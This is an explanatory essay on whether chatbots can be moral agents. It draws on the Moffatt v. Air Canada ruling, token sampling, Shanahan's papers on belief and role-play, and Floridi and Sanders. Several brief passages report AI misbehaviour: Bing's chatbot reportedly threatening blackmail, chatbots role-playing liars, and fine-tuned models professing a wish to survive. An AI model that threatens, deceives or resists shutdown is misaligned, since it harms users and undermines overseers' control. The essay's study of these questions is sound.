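# Can chatbots be moral agents if they cause outcomes but cannot judge them?

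## The argument in outline, and a case to test it on

A chatbot is a computer program that converses in ordinary language. Companies use chatbots to answer customers, and many people consult them about their health, money and private lives. Their replies can help or harm people, so philosophers have asked whether a chatbot can be a moral agent, a being that can act rightly or wrongly and be held responsible for it. According to one argument, chatbots are not moral agents because they cause outcomes but lack the capacity to evaluate and judge what they do, which responsibility requires. People have disputed every step of this argument.

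### Moffatt v. Air Canada

A small-claims case from British Columbia, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), makes the question concrete. On November 11, 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and the same day Moffatt looked on Air Canada's website for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The airline offers reduced fares to bereaved passengers, and its chatbot told Moffatt that a customer who had "already travelled" could still get the reduced rate by sending in a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers quotes the reply from a screenshot in the Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision. The reply was wrong, and it linked to a page on which Air Canada ruled out claims made after the trip.

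Moffatt paid $794.98 to fly out and $845.38 to fly back. An employee had said by phone that the bereavement fare would be about $380 each way. Moffatt applied for the difference on November 17, and months of emails followed. In February 2023 an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had given "misleading words", but the airline still did not pay the refund.

Rivers found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. Air Canada owed its customer a duty of care, it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and Moffatt had reasonably relied on the reply and lost money by it. He set the damages at $650.88, and interest and fees brought the order to $812.02. (The line items in the decision actually add up to damages of $670.88. Two slips of ten dollars each went the airline's way.)

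The case became well known because of the airline's defence. Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including the chatbot. Rivers wrote that this in effect made the chatbot a separate legal entity "responsible for its own actions", which he called "a remarkable submission". *A Word of Caution*, by the law firm McMillan, reports the "separate legal entity" claim as the airline's own argument, but the phrase is Rivers's paraphrase, and he added that Air Canada never explained its position. He answered that the chatbot "is still just a part of Air Canada's website", and that a wrong statement from a chatbot counts the same as one on a static page.

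The ruling concerns legal liability. Nobody before the tribunal argued about what the chatbot could judge, and Air Canada gave no information about how it worked. The chatbot was probably not a language model, because an airline spokesperson quoted in National Magazine's *Proving AI's misrepresentation* said that it was "developed before generative AI capabilities … became available." To use the case as a test, suppose that a current chatbot had sent Moffatt the same words, with the same result.

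A human clerk who carelessly gave that advice would deserve some blame, but a web page with the same mistake would deserve none, even if its author did. Rivers grouped the airline's chatbot with the web page. Whether a modern chatbot also belongs there depends on what it can do, which is easier to discuss after explaining how it produces its words.

### How a chatbot produces a reply

The core of a current chatbot is a language model, a neural network that takes a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) and returns a probability for each possible next token. Engineers train it on a very large body of human writing by adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, so that it gives a higher probability to the token that came next in the text.

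The network first computes a score s for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(s(i)/T) / Σ exp(s(j)/T), where the sum runs over all tokens j.

T is the "temperature", a setting the operator chooses. Suppose the text so far ends "kindly do so within", and the only serious candidates to come next are "90", "30" and "60", with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At T = 1, their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. Lowering T to 0.5 raises the probability of "90" to about 87%, and raising T to 2 lowers it to about 51%.

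The system then samples the next token, drawing it at random according to these probabilities. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (Keshet 2026) describes the usual variants. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Top-k sampling draws only from the k most probable tokens. Nucleus sampling draws from the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability passes a threshold. With a threshold of 90%, the token "60" would drop out of the example, because "90" and "30" already make up 91%. The system adds the drawn token to the text, runs the model again on the longer text, and repeats this until the reply is complete. The same question may therefore get "90 days" one time and "30 days" the next. The system doesn't look up Air Canada's policy at any point in this cycle, so the right answer has to come from the training or from text that someone has given to the model.

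A language model on its own only continues text. To produce a conversation, a surrounding program formats the exchange as a script with two parts, a user and an assistant. The model writes the assistant's lines, and the program stops it when the user's turn comes. The real user then types something, and the program gives the whole script back to the model. The system's only memory is this script and any notes it stores. Dai (2024) points out in *Beyond Personhood* that running the model does not update its weights, so making a decision does not change the model itself.

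Developers also fine-tune the model by training it further on examples of good replies and on ratings from people or from another model that applies written principles. Keshet's claim that training involves no sampling is true only of the stage in which the network learns to predict existing text. Much fine-tuning samples whole replies from the model, scores them and makes the better ones more probable. Some models learn to write out intermediate steps before they answer. A chatbot may also have tools. The surrounding program treats certain outputs as commands, carries them out (a web search, a check of the booking records, perhaps a refund) and adds the result to the script.

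"Chatbot" here means this whole assembly, and "bare model" means the network alone. The difference matters for the argument because a system that can look up a policy and check its draft against that policy may be able to do things the bare model cannot.

### Agents, patients and two kinds of responsibility

A moral agent is a being that can do wrong, and a moral patient is one that can be wronged. A newborn baby is a moral patient but not yet a moral agent, and most adults are both. The argument concerns only agency. Someone who accepts it may still think chatbots could one day be moral patients, or be sure they never will be.

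Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, describe a further notion, moral competence, which is the capacity to identify and evaluate morally relevant considerations and to produce judgements that fit the context. They distinguish it from moral agency, which means acting for moral reasons and bearing responsibility for one's conduct. A system could in principle give excellent moral advice and still not be the kind of thing we blame.

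"Responsible" is ambiguous too. A storm is responsible for a fallen tree, and a faulty brake for a crash, only in the causal sense that they brought the outcome about. Moral responsibility means being a fit target of praise or blame for what one did. In Keshet's example, a person hurts someone during an epileptic seizure. The person's body causes the harm, but nobody sensible blames the person for it. Legal liability differs from both, since a tribunal can make a company pay without settling who, if anyone, deserves moral blame.

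Others use "moral agent" less strictly. *Moral Agency in Silico* (2024) draws on the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who holds that a system can be a moral agent without being conscious, as long as it acts autonomously and in line with ethical goals. On that basis, the paper counts language models as "partial moral agents". The disagreement is partly about how to define the term, but *Moral Agency in Silico* also claims that language models respond to reasons, and whether they can do so doesn't depend on the definition.

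### The four steps

The argument runs as follows.

1. Chatbots cause outcomes that matter morally.
2. A being is morally responsible for what it does only if it has the capacity to evaluate and judge what it does.
3. Chatbots lack this capacity.
4. So chatbots are not morally responsible for what they do and, in the strict sense, are not moral agents.

The conclusion follows from premises 2 and 3 alone, so the argument would be just as valid without premise 1. If responsibility requires a certain capacity and chatbots lack it, then chatbots are not responsible. Since a moral agent in the strict sense is a being that can be held responsible, they are not moral agents either. A chatbot with a hundred million users would be no more responsible than one nobody had ever used, so evidence about how much good or harm chatbots do cannot affect the conclusion.

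Premise 1 explains why the question matters. Moffatt lost several hundred dollars because of a chatbot's words, and if the chatbot cannot be to blame, someone else may be. Freire and colleagues worry that companies may try to escape blame by attributing failures to their AI "agent". Air Canada's defence, as Rivers understood it, came close to doing that with a much simpler program.

Premise 2 requires a capacity, which an agent can have without using it. The careless clerk did not consider whether the advice was right, but is still open to blame because a person in that job can consider it and should have. The premise is therefore consistent with people often acting without thinking. Similarly, one thoughtless reply from a chatbot does not establish premise 3.

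Most of the difficulty is in what "evaluate and judge" means. To evaluate something is to assess it as better or worse by a standard. To judge is to take a claim to be true, or an act to be right or wrong, and to be committed to that verdict. A spam filter evaluates messages by scoring them against a standard, but it would be odd to say it is committed to anything. The phrase has to mean the same thing in premises 2 and 3. If evaluation alone is enough for responsibility, premise 3 looks doubtful, since a chatbot can, at least sometimes, pick the more accurate of two draft replies. If responsibility requires commitment to a verdict, premise 3 is easier to defend, but premise 2 becomes a stronger claim and needs a stronger defence.

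### Today's chatbots and possible ones

Premise 3 can mean that the chatbots now in use lack the capacity, or that no chatbot could ever have it. Experiments on existing systems can help test the first claim, but they cannot show that no future system will do better. The second claim needs an argument about what a language model is, or about what any machine is.

In *AI Mimicry and Human Dignity*, van der Rijt, Coelho Mollo and Vaassen (2025) limit their argument to "current chatbots", which they believe lack the moral and rational capacities that genuine respect between persons requires. Keshet's argument is broader and is meant to apply to any system that learns by next-token prediction and generates its output by sampling, including models that take in images or write out their reasoning. It would therefore also apply to bigger or better-trained models of the same type, but not to machines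 built on some other principle.

The neighbouring debate on consciousness shows how much a claim about present AI can differ from one about future AI. Freire and colleagues report a survey of AI researchers whose median estimate was a 1% chance that AI systems with subjective experience existed in 2024, 25% that they would by 2034, and 70% by 2100. These are only opinions, and consciousness is not the same thing as judgement, but it would be reasonable to treat premise 3 similarly and be nearly sure that it holds for current chatbots but far less sure that it will hold for future ones. The argument would then show only that chatbots are not moral agents yet.

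### Published relatives of the argument

The four steps are a reconstruction. No published paper seems to contain the argument in exactly this form, though several come near it.

Of the arguments set out in numbered premises, Keshet's is the closest to this one. He argues that moral responsibility requires "commitment-bearing agency", which he equates with the free will that responsibility needs. A system has such agency only if its intentional states have meaning for the system itself and it can take its actions as its own. A thermometer's reading, by contrast, has meaning only for the people who look at it. Keshet holds that language models meet neither condition and so are not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility. His argument has the same structure as the four steps, but it requires commitment and ownership where premise 2 requires evaluation. A reader who becomes convinced that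 chatbots can evaluate moral reasons quite well must reject premise 3 on its weaker reading, but could still agree with Keshet.

The best source for premise 2 is *Group Agency*, by the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, which Dai applies to language models. List and Pettit give three conditions for holding an agent responsible. The agent must face a choice between something good or bad, right or wrong. It must have "judgmental capacity", meaning the understanding and access to evidence needed to make normative judgements about the options. And it must have the control needed to choose between them. An agent that cannot form normative judgements fails the second condition and so cannot be held responsible, which is premise 2 in other words.

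Dai agrees that AI systems fail the test, but mostly because they lack control. She allows that current or future systems may well represent complex moral judgements, but a model can produce the sentence "action A is better than action B" without being able to do either. She grants that models do have control when generating text, which makes Moffatt's case useful because the harmful act consisted entirely of text. A language-model chatbot in the same position could have given the true answer instead, so a lack of control does not obviously excuse it, and the question is again whether it can judge. Dai also worries that this kind of control covers only single pieces of text and not broader patterns of harm, but that matters less here because a single reply did the damage.

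Other papers reach similar conclusions by different routes. *Beyond Bullshit*, a paper on chatbots' apologies, holds that a chatbot can offer only a rote apology, because a real one takes capacities that chatbots lack. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) also denies that accountability can pass to machines, but treats capacities as secondary. It focuses on whether a system has standing within human practices of holding one another to account, a standing that people confer on one another. If that is right, premise 2 is wrong to base responsibility on capacities instead of standing, though the conclusion still holds.

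*Asymmetric Communication* also says that the computer scientist Murray Shanahan reaches a similar view from another direction. Shanahan's 2023 papers support premise 3, and the reconstruction relies on them. But they are about belief, truth and role play, and Shanahan did not draw conclusions from them about moral responsibility.

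## What Murray Shanahan wrote about judgement and action in language models

In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Murray Shanahan (2022) of Imperial College London wrote that a language model "is not in the business of making judgements". This is the closest his work comes to premise 3, the claim that chatbots cannot evaluate and judge what they do. But he was writing about the bare model, and about judgements of what is true. He posted the paper in December 2022 and revised it in February 2023. The 2024 journal version keeps the sentence word for word, but in it he is more generous about the systems that engineers build around the model.

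### Bob, BOT and the bare model

People use "large language model" for both the bare model and products like ChatGPT, but Shanahan asks readers to distinguish the two. On his account, someone who types "The first person to walk on the Moon was" is really asking the network which words are likely to come next, given the statistics of published writing. "Neil Armstrong" is a good answer to that question. In the same way, "Twinkle twinkle" gets "little star", and a sentence about where Frodo Baggins went after the destruction of the ring gets "the Shire". The network performs the same operation each time, although a reader sees the first answer as a fact about the world, the second as a line from a nursery rhyme and the third as a fact about a novel.

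In Shanahan's main example, Alice asks Bob which country is south of Rwanda, and Bob says he thinks it's Burundi. Bob is often wrong about such things, so Alice also asks BOT, an imaginary question-answering system that contains a language model, and gets the same answer. Shanahan uses the example to ask whether Bob and BOT both knew the answer.

Bob understands that a person is asking and that his answer will affect what she believes, and he means to inform her. He can also check his answer by going to look, consulting a book, asking someone who knows the region, or arguing it out with friends. BOT's turn-taking program puts a hidden script before Alice's question. In the script, a "clever and knowledgeable" AI agent answers a few sample questions, and the model continues the script. Shanahan denies that BOT intends to tell Alice anything or knows that a person is there.

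Shanahan doesn't mind if Alice says casually that BOT knew the answer. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this the intentional stance, which means treating a thing as if it were a rational agent to make sense of its behaviour. People say that their phone "thinks" they are in the car park, and nobody is misled. Shanahan worries that language models are so convincing that people will start to take such remarks literally.

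Shanahan's reasoning about judgements is roughly that a system has beliefs in the full sense only if it can tell truth from falsehood. To do that, it must be able to check its words against something outside itself, such as the world or the agreement of other speakers, and revise them when they don't fit. The bare model has no access to anything like this, so it has no beliefs in the full sense and makes no judgements.

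Shanahan also argues that even if a model knows which words tend to follow which, it is a category mistake to count this as knowing about Burundi. Knowing that "little" tends to follow "Twinkle, twinkle" is not knowing *that twinkle twinkle little*, since there is no such fact.

A more serious objection is that training may have produced mechanisms inside the network that deserve to be called knowledge. The network had to become very good at prediction, and having something like beliefs might be the best way to do that. Shanahan replies that the mechanisms, whatever they are, "cannot in themselves be sensitive to the truth or otherwise" of the predicted words. He accepts that a model encodes knowledge, including everyday knowledge that no encyclopedia contains, but an encyclopedia also encodes knowledge without believing its entries.

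This reply claims more than Shanahan's reason supports. A model with no access to the world can't check a claim against it, but something inside the model could still separate true sentences from false ones. The people who wrote the training text did have access to the world, and their writing partly reflects it. A network trained on thousands of consistent accounts of journeys and borders in central Africa might well develop a pattern that sorts true claims about Burundi from false ones. Shanahan could answer that such a pattern tracks what people wrote and would reproduce their mistakes. That is fair, but he would then be granting that the model has some sensitivity to truth and objecting only that this sensitivity is second-hand. His argument gives good support to the claim that a bare model can't correct itself by looking at the world, but weaker support to the claim that it can't evaluate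 statements at all.

### From a text box to a robot

Shanahan then adds parts to the bare model one at a time and asks how far each addition justifies talk of belief. With the whole dialogue system, the idea of belief at least makes sense, and "there is no category error here". His answer for BOT is still no, because BOT can't use the words "true" and "false" in all the ways people use them. The journal version adds that to credit BOT with real beliefs would imply an "answerability to external reality" that a system cannot get just by exchanging text with a user. (He means that the world can show a claim to be wrong. He isn't talking about whether anyone could ask BOT to justify itself.)

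Shanahan next considers a system that regularly consults Wikipedia or some other reliable source and corrects its output accordingly. In the preprint, he concedes only that the intentional stance becomes more compelling for the system as a whole, and he stresses how unlike Alice it is, since she looks things up as an animal who shares a world and a language with others. In the journal version, he keeps this contrast but concedes more. He writes that consulting outside sources gives the system "a form of access to an external reality", and that the word "belief" becomes "a little less misleading", since people could expect such a system to look for evidence and change its output in response.

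Shanahan thinks that adding images gives only limited support for saying a language model has beliefs. A model trained on pairs of pictures and captions may produce "This is a picture of a dog" because of the dog, or because of a kennel that tends to appear in pictures of dogs. He imagines a better system that would form hypotheses about an image, verify them (perhaps by asking a person) and then fine-tune the model to stop making the false statements. He thinks talk of belief would be less problematic for such a system, but most systems of the time didn't work that way.

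The last step is to give the language model a body. Shanahan's example is SayCan, a robot system that a user might ask to clean up a spill. The language model scores how useful possible actions would be, such as finding a sponge. A separate module uses the robot's sensors to estimate which actions are currently feasible, and the system picks the action with the best combined score. Words now help connect what the robot perceives to what it does. Shanahan remains cautious because the model learned language from text alone, without ever doing anything together with other speakers, and because the robot uses language for so little.

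Shanahan's later note, *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), gives an everyday example of what the simpler systems lack. A chatbot asked whether a nearby pot is full of water cannot walk over, look in and report back. Shanahan regards situations in which a person finds something out like this, and adjusts what they say and do, as the original setting for the word "belief".

The advice that harmed Moffatt differs from the pot example because an airline's refund rule exists mostly in documents, and the web page where the airline states the rule is about as close to the fact as anyone can get. A conscientious clerk would have checked the rule by reading that page. A chatbot with a tool for opening web pages could do the same, and the reply to Moffatt already contained the link. The clerk and such a chatbot may differ deeply in other ways, but both would have access to the relevant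 fact.

Such chatbots soon existed. In *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica*, Shanahan (2024) wrote that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini "are more than simple conversational agents", because they handle images and call on search engines and other programs. His flat "no" about belief concerned BOT, and by his account the main commercial chatbots could already do more than BOT.

### Reasoning and fine-tuning

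Shanahan writes that whether a language model can reason is "harder to settle" than whether it has beliefs. In formal logic, whether an argument is valid doesn't depend on what its sentences are about. If all squirgles are splonky and Gilfred is a squirgle, then Gilfred is splonky, and we can infer this without access to any squirgles. So the objection that a language model lacks access to the world doesn't apply to reasoning.

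Shanahan also questions whether language models reason. A model prompted with worked examples will write out several steps of argument, and often the steps are valid and the answer is correct. According to Shanahan, it does this by imitating well-formed arguments in its training text or its prompt. People can trust a theorem prover because the chain of causes inside the program mirrors the chain of inferences in the proof. A bare model has no such guarantee. Researchers would have to find the right kind of mechanism inside it, or put it inside a larger program that enforces the right structure. Shanahan and his colleagues tried the second approach in other work. In the meantime, he advises caution about the word "reasoning" but doesn't deny that models can reason.

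This matters for the argument because much moral thinking involves applying a rule to a case. For example, one shouldn't give a customer false advice about money; this advice is false; so one shouldn't give it. Shanahan's point about access concerns the second step, finding out whether the advice is false, and not the inference. Anyone who denies that a chatbot can draw the conclusion would have to rely on his doubt about imitation, which he leaves open.

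Shanahan thinks fine-tuning only slightly changes the question put to a language model. He invents a politician, Boris Frump, whom half the public adores and the other half despises. A raw model might be equally likely to continue the words "Boris Frump is a" with a compliment or with something crude. After fine-tuning on the preferences of raters who like neutrality, it will produce something like "a well-known politician". The question is now which words are likely to follow and would also please the raters. Shanahan says the result is still a model of the distribution of words in human language, "albeit one that has been slightly skewed".

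Shanahan supports this with a thought experiment. He imagines training a network from scratch on ratings alone, with an astronomical number of raters and geological stretches of time. It would begin by producing random strings, the raters would favour the occasional meaningful fragment, and eventually the network would match one that had learned by prediction. He concludes that the finished network matters more than how it was trained. This is in slight tension with his criticism of SayCan, which was partly that its model had learned language in the wrong way.

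Fine-tuning also weakens the claim that a model has no external standard to meet. Shanahan mentions agreement with other language users as one such standard, and the raters' verdicts are a rough version of it. Those verdicts affect the weights during training, but the model can't consult the raters during a conversation, so it can't check its answers as Bob can. Still, the trained network favours some replies over others by a standard that people supplied, which is evaluation in the thin sense. Whether it is more than that depends on whether the raters rewarded true answers or just agreeable ones.

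### Chatbots as role players

In *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (*Nature*, 2023), Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds looked for a way to describe chatbots in ordinary psychological terms without attributing minds to them. They suggest thinking of a chatbot, which they call a "dialogue agent", as playing a part.

The hidden text at the start of a conversation describes a character, usually a helpful assistant, and the model's most likely continuation is roughly what that character would say. Everything the user types is added to this text, so a user can change the character into one far from what the designers wrote. In February 2023, users of Microsoft's Bing chatbot reported that it had threatened blackmail and declared its love. The training text contains many stories about rejected lovers and machines that turn on people, and a conversation that begins to resemble one of these stories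 is likely to continue like it.

A chatbot is more like an improviser who hasn't settled on a character than an actor who knows a scripted part in advance. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions, in which a user asks the chatbot to think of an object and then tries to guess it with yes-or-no questions. The chatbot makes each answer fit the earlier ones without picking an object, whereas a human player would pick one and stick to it. Each answer narrows the set of objects that the game could be about.

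In the test, the user gives up, asks what the object is, and then has the system generate its last reply again. Suppose a violin, a cello and a guitar all fit the answers so far, and the model gives them probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. The chance that the second reply names a different object from the first is 1 − (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²), or 62%. An honest person who had been thinking of a cello would name it both times.

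The example supports the argument because judgement, in the sense premise 3 needs, involves being committed to a verdict, and the chatbot here seems committed to nothing. But Shanahan and his co-authors add in a footnote that this shortcoming is easy to overcome. The system could start by writing the name of the object in a hidden monologue, and its later answers would then have to fit that name. Many chatbots now write out intermediate steps before they reply, so the result for a plain dialogue system may not apply to them. A written note isn't obviously a commitment in the full sense, but it does determine what the chatbot says later.

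The paper calls the characters that a model can play simulacra, and it calls the apparatus that produces them, the raw model together with sampling and an interface, the simulator. A simulacrum can appear to have beliefs and goals. The simulator has none, "not even simulated versions". The paper describes this as "role-play all the way down", with no schemer playing parts for hidden purposes and no true voice underneath for a user to expose.

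Shanahan and his co-authors write that a dialogue agent "acts, but it doesn't act *for itself*", while the simulator has no agency at all. It isn't entirely clear what separates the two, since a dialogue agent seems to be just the simulator at work on a particular script. They probably mean to contrast a running conversation, in which things happen, with the machinery that makes it possible. The remark supports the reconstructed argument less than it seems to, because they deny only that the chatbot has ends of its own. That leaves open whether the chatbot can assess what it is doing, and a person who acts purely on someone else's behalf may assess it very well.

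A human who says something false may be sincerely mistaken, lying or making things up, and how much we blame them depends heavily on which it is. Shanahan and colleagues argue that, taken literally, only making things up fits a chatbot, because the other two require beliefs and intentions. They then describe all three as kinds of role play and explain how to tell them apart from the chatbot's behaviour. If an investigator generates the reply many times and the answers vary widely in meaning, the chatbot is making things up. If the answers stay the same, it may be playing an honest character with wrong information in its weights, like a model trained before December 2022 that still names France as football's world champion. It may also be playing a liar, which asking in different contexts should reveal. A chatbot that plays a crooked car dealer will deceive one buyer about the car's age and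 another about its mileage, depending on what each already knows, so an investigator who plays both buyers can catch it.

Suppose an investigator ran this test on the modern chatbot that misled Moffatt. If it answered "90 days" all hundred times, it would resemble a clerk who had learned the wrong rule, but if every answer were different, it would resemble one who makes up policy on the spot, whom people would blame more. Under the role-play account, an engineer can see and use this difference, but it isn't a difference in what the chatbot believed.

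Shanahan and his co-authors focus "throughout" on the base model, before any fine-tuning by reinforcement learning. They call the effect of fine-tuning on their metaphor "unclear" and allow that the distinction between simulator and simulacra may start to break down. They still think it wrong to take a fine-tuned chatbot's professed wish to survive at face value, and they cite experiments in which training on human feedback made models profess such a wish more often. But nearly everyone who uses a chatbot uses a fine-tuned one. If training has pushed a model towards one stable character across millions of conversations, it is less informative to describe the model as only playing a part, because it may play hardly any other.

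Describing a chatbot as playing a role does not make it safe. If it can send email or use a bank account, its role-played acts have real consequences, and a user who has sent real money to a real account will find little comfort in learning that the chatbot was only playing a role. Shanahan and his co-authors write that the distinction between really acting for oneself and playing someone who does then "starts to look a little moot". They are discussing safety at that point, and the distinction may well be moot when the question is about harm. It could still be decisive for a question about blame, because people do ask whether the one who did the harm had any purpose in doing it.

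### The later papers

Some readers took *Talking About Large Language Models* to mean that a chatbot is *just* a next-token predictor and therefore can't have beliefs. In the 2024 note, Shanahan rejected that reading and partly blamed his own phrasing. He follows the later Ludwig Wittgenstein, who looked at how people use a word in everyday life instead of asking what the thing behind the word really is. When Shanahan writes that language models do not literally have beliefs, he means that the word "belief" isn't always appropriate for what a chatbot says, even where it would be appropriate for a person who said the same thing. He had made his strongest statements about the bare model, which he calls "hardly an interesting case" because it does nothing until someone builds it into a larger system.

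Premise 3 seems to state a fact about what chatbots lack, whereas Shanahan offers advice on how to speak, which can go out of date. He expects that living with these systems may change how people use words like "believes" and "thinks". In *Large Language Models*, an undated overview of his work, Shanahan writes of the inability to find things out by interacting with the world, "This isn't an inherent limitation." One could rebuild the argument in his terms as a case for not calling chatbots responsible at present, but that version would not support the stronger claim that no chatbot could ever judge.

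In *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica*, Shanahan goes further. He thinks that as chatbots get more ways of consulting the world, deliberate more before they act and can do more things, it becomes more legitimate to say literally that they have beliefs, and the gap between role play and "authenticity" gradually closes. He extends this to goals and intentions, up to a point. A chatbot playing an assistant may make a plan for a user, buy the items and send the emails. The purchases and emails are real, and in this narrow setting he sees little difference between playing an agent with intentions and being one.

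Shanahan is reluctant to attribute desires to such a system. He writes that its goals don't reflect any needs of its own, because it has none, "not even a desire to help the user". It has no body, no personal history and no memory of its own life. Here too, he adds that a longer lifetime and a persistent memory might change this.

The same paper has a short section on ethics, about chatbots as moral patients. Shanahan worries about a community that decides its chatbots can suffer and then puts their welfare above that of other people. He doesn't discuss whether a chatbot could do wrong or be morally responsible.

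In *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*, Shanahan (2025) lists several things a chatbot's "I" might refer to: the trained model in the abstract, the process running in a data centre, all the copies serving users at one time, the single copy serving this user, or the model together with the saved state of one conversation. He thinks nobody has to choose among them. If a chatbot replies "I am still learning", "I" must refer to something beyond the present conversation, because the model will not be retrained during it. If it denies a remark it made to the same user in another window, "I" refers to something confined to the current conversation. A self of this second kind begins with the conversation, is inactive whenever the user is silent, and consists of a transcript and a program, which anyone can copy, edit or continue with a different model.

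This makes it difficult to assign blame, whether or not a chatbot can judge. Moffatt was still complaining three months after the chat. If the culprit was the self of that one conversation, little of it remained by then, and if it was the underlying model, that model was giving other customers other answers at the same time. Shanahan doesn't discuss blame here either, and he deliberately leaves out systems with tools, step-by-step reasoning or memory between conversations, so the difficulty may be smaller for those. He and Comşa also wrote about self-knowledge in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025).

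### From truth to right and wrong

Shanahan writes about truth, while premise 3 is about acts. The safest way to connect them is that judging an act depends on beliefs about facts. A clerk who judges that it would be wrong to send Moffatt a certain reply must believe that the reply is false, or might be, and that Moffatt will rely on it. A being that takes nothing to be true can't make that judgement. So if the bare model makes no judgements about what is true, it makes none about whether its output is morally wrong. Shanahan doesn't draw this inference, but it seems sound. His qualifications also apply to it, so the more comfortably the word "belief" fits a system, the less the inference counts against the system's ability to judge its acts.

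Someone could instead apply Shanahan's point about access directly to moral claims, but it is hard to say what a person checks "that was unfair to Moffatt" against, since nobody can go and look, as they can with the pot. People test such claims by comparing cases, hearing from those affected and arguing with one another, mostly in words. If agreement with other speakers counts as an outside criterion, a chatbot has some access to it through its training and its users' objections. If it doesn't count, a lot of human moral judgement lacks an outside criterion too. Someone might reply that moral words only make sense among beings who can be hurt and let down. That would fit Shanahan's view that humans understand and trust one another because they share a form of life, but he doesn't extend that argument to moral words, so anyone relying on it would have to do so themselves.

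The fact that a model doesn't judge also doesn't prove that a chatbot built on it doesn't, just as people can add although no single nerve cell can. The inference is harmless for BOT, because the program around the model only manages the turns and Shanahan gives separate reasons for his verdict on BOT. It fails for a chatbot that looks up the policy, compares its draft with it and corrects the draft. Whether to call that judging is an open question, and Shanahan advises caution about it in his papers.

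Shanahan's denial that chatbots have desires of their own holds up better, since he applies it to systems with tools as well. But premise 2 requires a capacity to evaluate and judge, not desires. An argument based on that denial would be closer to Keshet's, which requires that a system's actions be its own. It would also need a reason to think that only a being with something at stake can be to blame.

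## Whether causing harm or benefit makes a chatbot an agent

When Shanahan says that a chatbot acts, though not for itself, he assumes that it acts at all. Causing an effect isn't enough to count as acting. A clerk who faints and knocks a customer's papers into a shredder has caused a loss without acting. A toddler who feeds the papers into the shredder for fun has acted, but nobody would hold a toddler morally responsible for it. A clerk who shreds them to save work has acted and is open to blame. Premise 1 is only that chatbots cause outcomes that matter morally, which is also true of the clerk who fainted. Philosophers disagree about whether chatbots act, as the toddler does, and some would call the toddler a moral agent as well as the second clerk.

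### What makes an event an action

Most philosophers who write about action start from an account that Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson developed in the 1950s and 1960s. On this account, an event is someone's action if it is intentional under at least one description. In Davidson's example, a man flips a switch, which turns on the light and, unknown to him, alerts a burglar. This is all one event, and because he meant to turn on the light, alerting the burglar is also something he did. If someone had bumped him into the switch, none of this would have been his action.

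Anscombe held that an action is intentional when one can ask the agent why they are doing it and expect a reason. Davidson added that the reason, a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it, must cause the action.

By this standard, a careless clerk who gives a customer the wrong refund rule misleads the customer, because the clerk intended to answer the question, even without intending to mislead. A chatbot that sends the same words performs the act of misleading only if it, too, did something intentionally, such as answering the question. It would have to want to answer, or have some similar attitude, and believe that these words would answer the question. A chatbot will give a reason when a user asks why it said something, but it may compose that reason on the spot, and Anscombe's question is about the reason that led to the words at the time. So on the standard account, whether a chatbot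 acts depends on whether it has beliefs and aims. Shanahan denied that the simplest systems have them and was less sure about later ones.

Other accounts of agency require much less. Some philosophers count anything that steers towards a goal as an agent, so a bacterium that swims towards sugar qualifies even though it has no beliefs about sugar. AbuMusab notes in *LLMs belong in our social ontology as social agents* that such minimal accounts can include plants and factory robot arms. On this view, a chatbot that looks for a flight, finds it full and tries another date is clearly an agent. A chatbot that only writes a reply is a less clear case, because someone has to decide whether its goal is to please the user, give correct information or just finish the text. Even if it counts as an agent, little follows morally, because bacteria also count as agents in this sense and nobody blames them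 for what they do.

### Floridi and Sanders on "mind-less morality"

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Floridi and Sanders (2004) wanted a concept of moral agent that does not require free will, mental states or responsibility. They start from the idea that whether something is an agent depends on the level of abstraction at which one describes it.

A level of abstraction is a set of observables, which are the features an observer has decided to track, each with its range of possible values. In their example, three people discuss an unnamed object. Anne says it has an anti-theft device and has had only one owner, Ben says the engine isn't the original one, and Carole says spare parts are expensive. They are probably talking about a car, which Anne describes as an owner would, Ben as a mechanic would and Carole as an insurer would. Each description can be correct, but one may suit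 a given purpose better than another.

At a very abstract level, an agent is anything that produces an effect on its surroundings. A man called Jan is then an agent, but so is an earthquake. Floridi and Sanders reject this level because it leaves out too much, and they add three criteria:

- *Interactivity*: the agent and its environment can act on each other.
- *Autonomy*: the agent can change its state without anything outside it prompting the change.
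- *Adaptability*: the agent's interactions can change the rules by which it changes state, so that it seems to learn from experience.

They use Menace, a matchbox machine that Donald Michie designed to learn noughts and crosses, to show how these depend on the level of abstraction. Menace has about 300 boxes, one for each position it may face, and the coloured beads in each box stand for the possible moves. The operator draws a bead at random from the box for the current position and plays that move. After a loss, the operator removes the beads drawn in that game. For each bead drawn, the operator puts back two of the same colour after a draw and four after a win. Eventually Menace stops losing.

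Someone who watches a single game sees Menace respond to its opponent and move unpredictably, but doesn't see it learn. Someone who watches a whole tournament also sees it improve, so at that level it meets all three criteria and is an agent. But anyone who opens the boxes will find that the rule was always to draw a bead at random, and only the number of beads has changed. At this level Menace isn't adaptive, so it isn't an agent. Since users of commercial software can rarely look inside it, Floridi and Sanders think the tournament view is usually the right one for programs.

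Floridi and Sanders count any agent that can cause moral good or evil as a moral agent. They imagine two carers in a hospital who both take in information about their patients, make flexible decisions and revise their methods. One kills a patient and the other cures one. One carer is a human being and the other is a program, but an observer can't tell which is which. They argue that this observer has no grounds for calling only one of the carers a moral agent.

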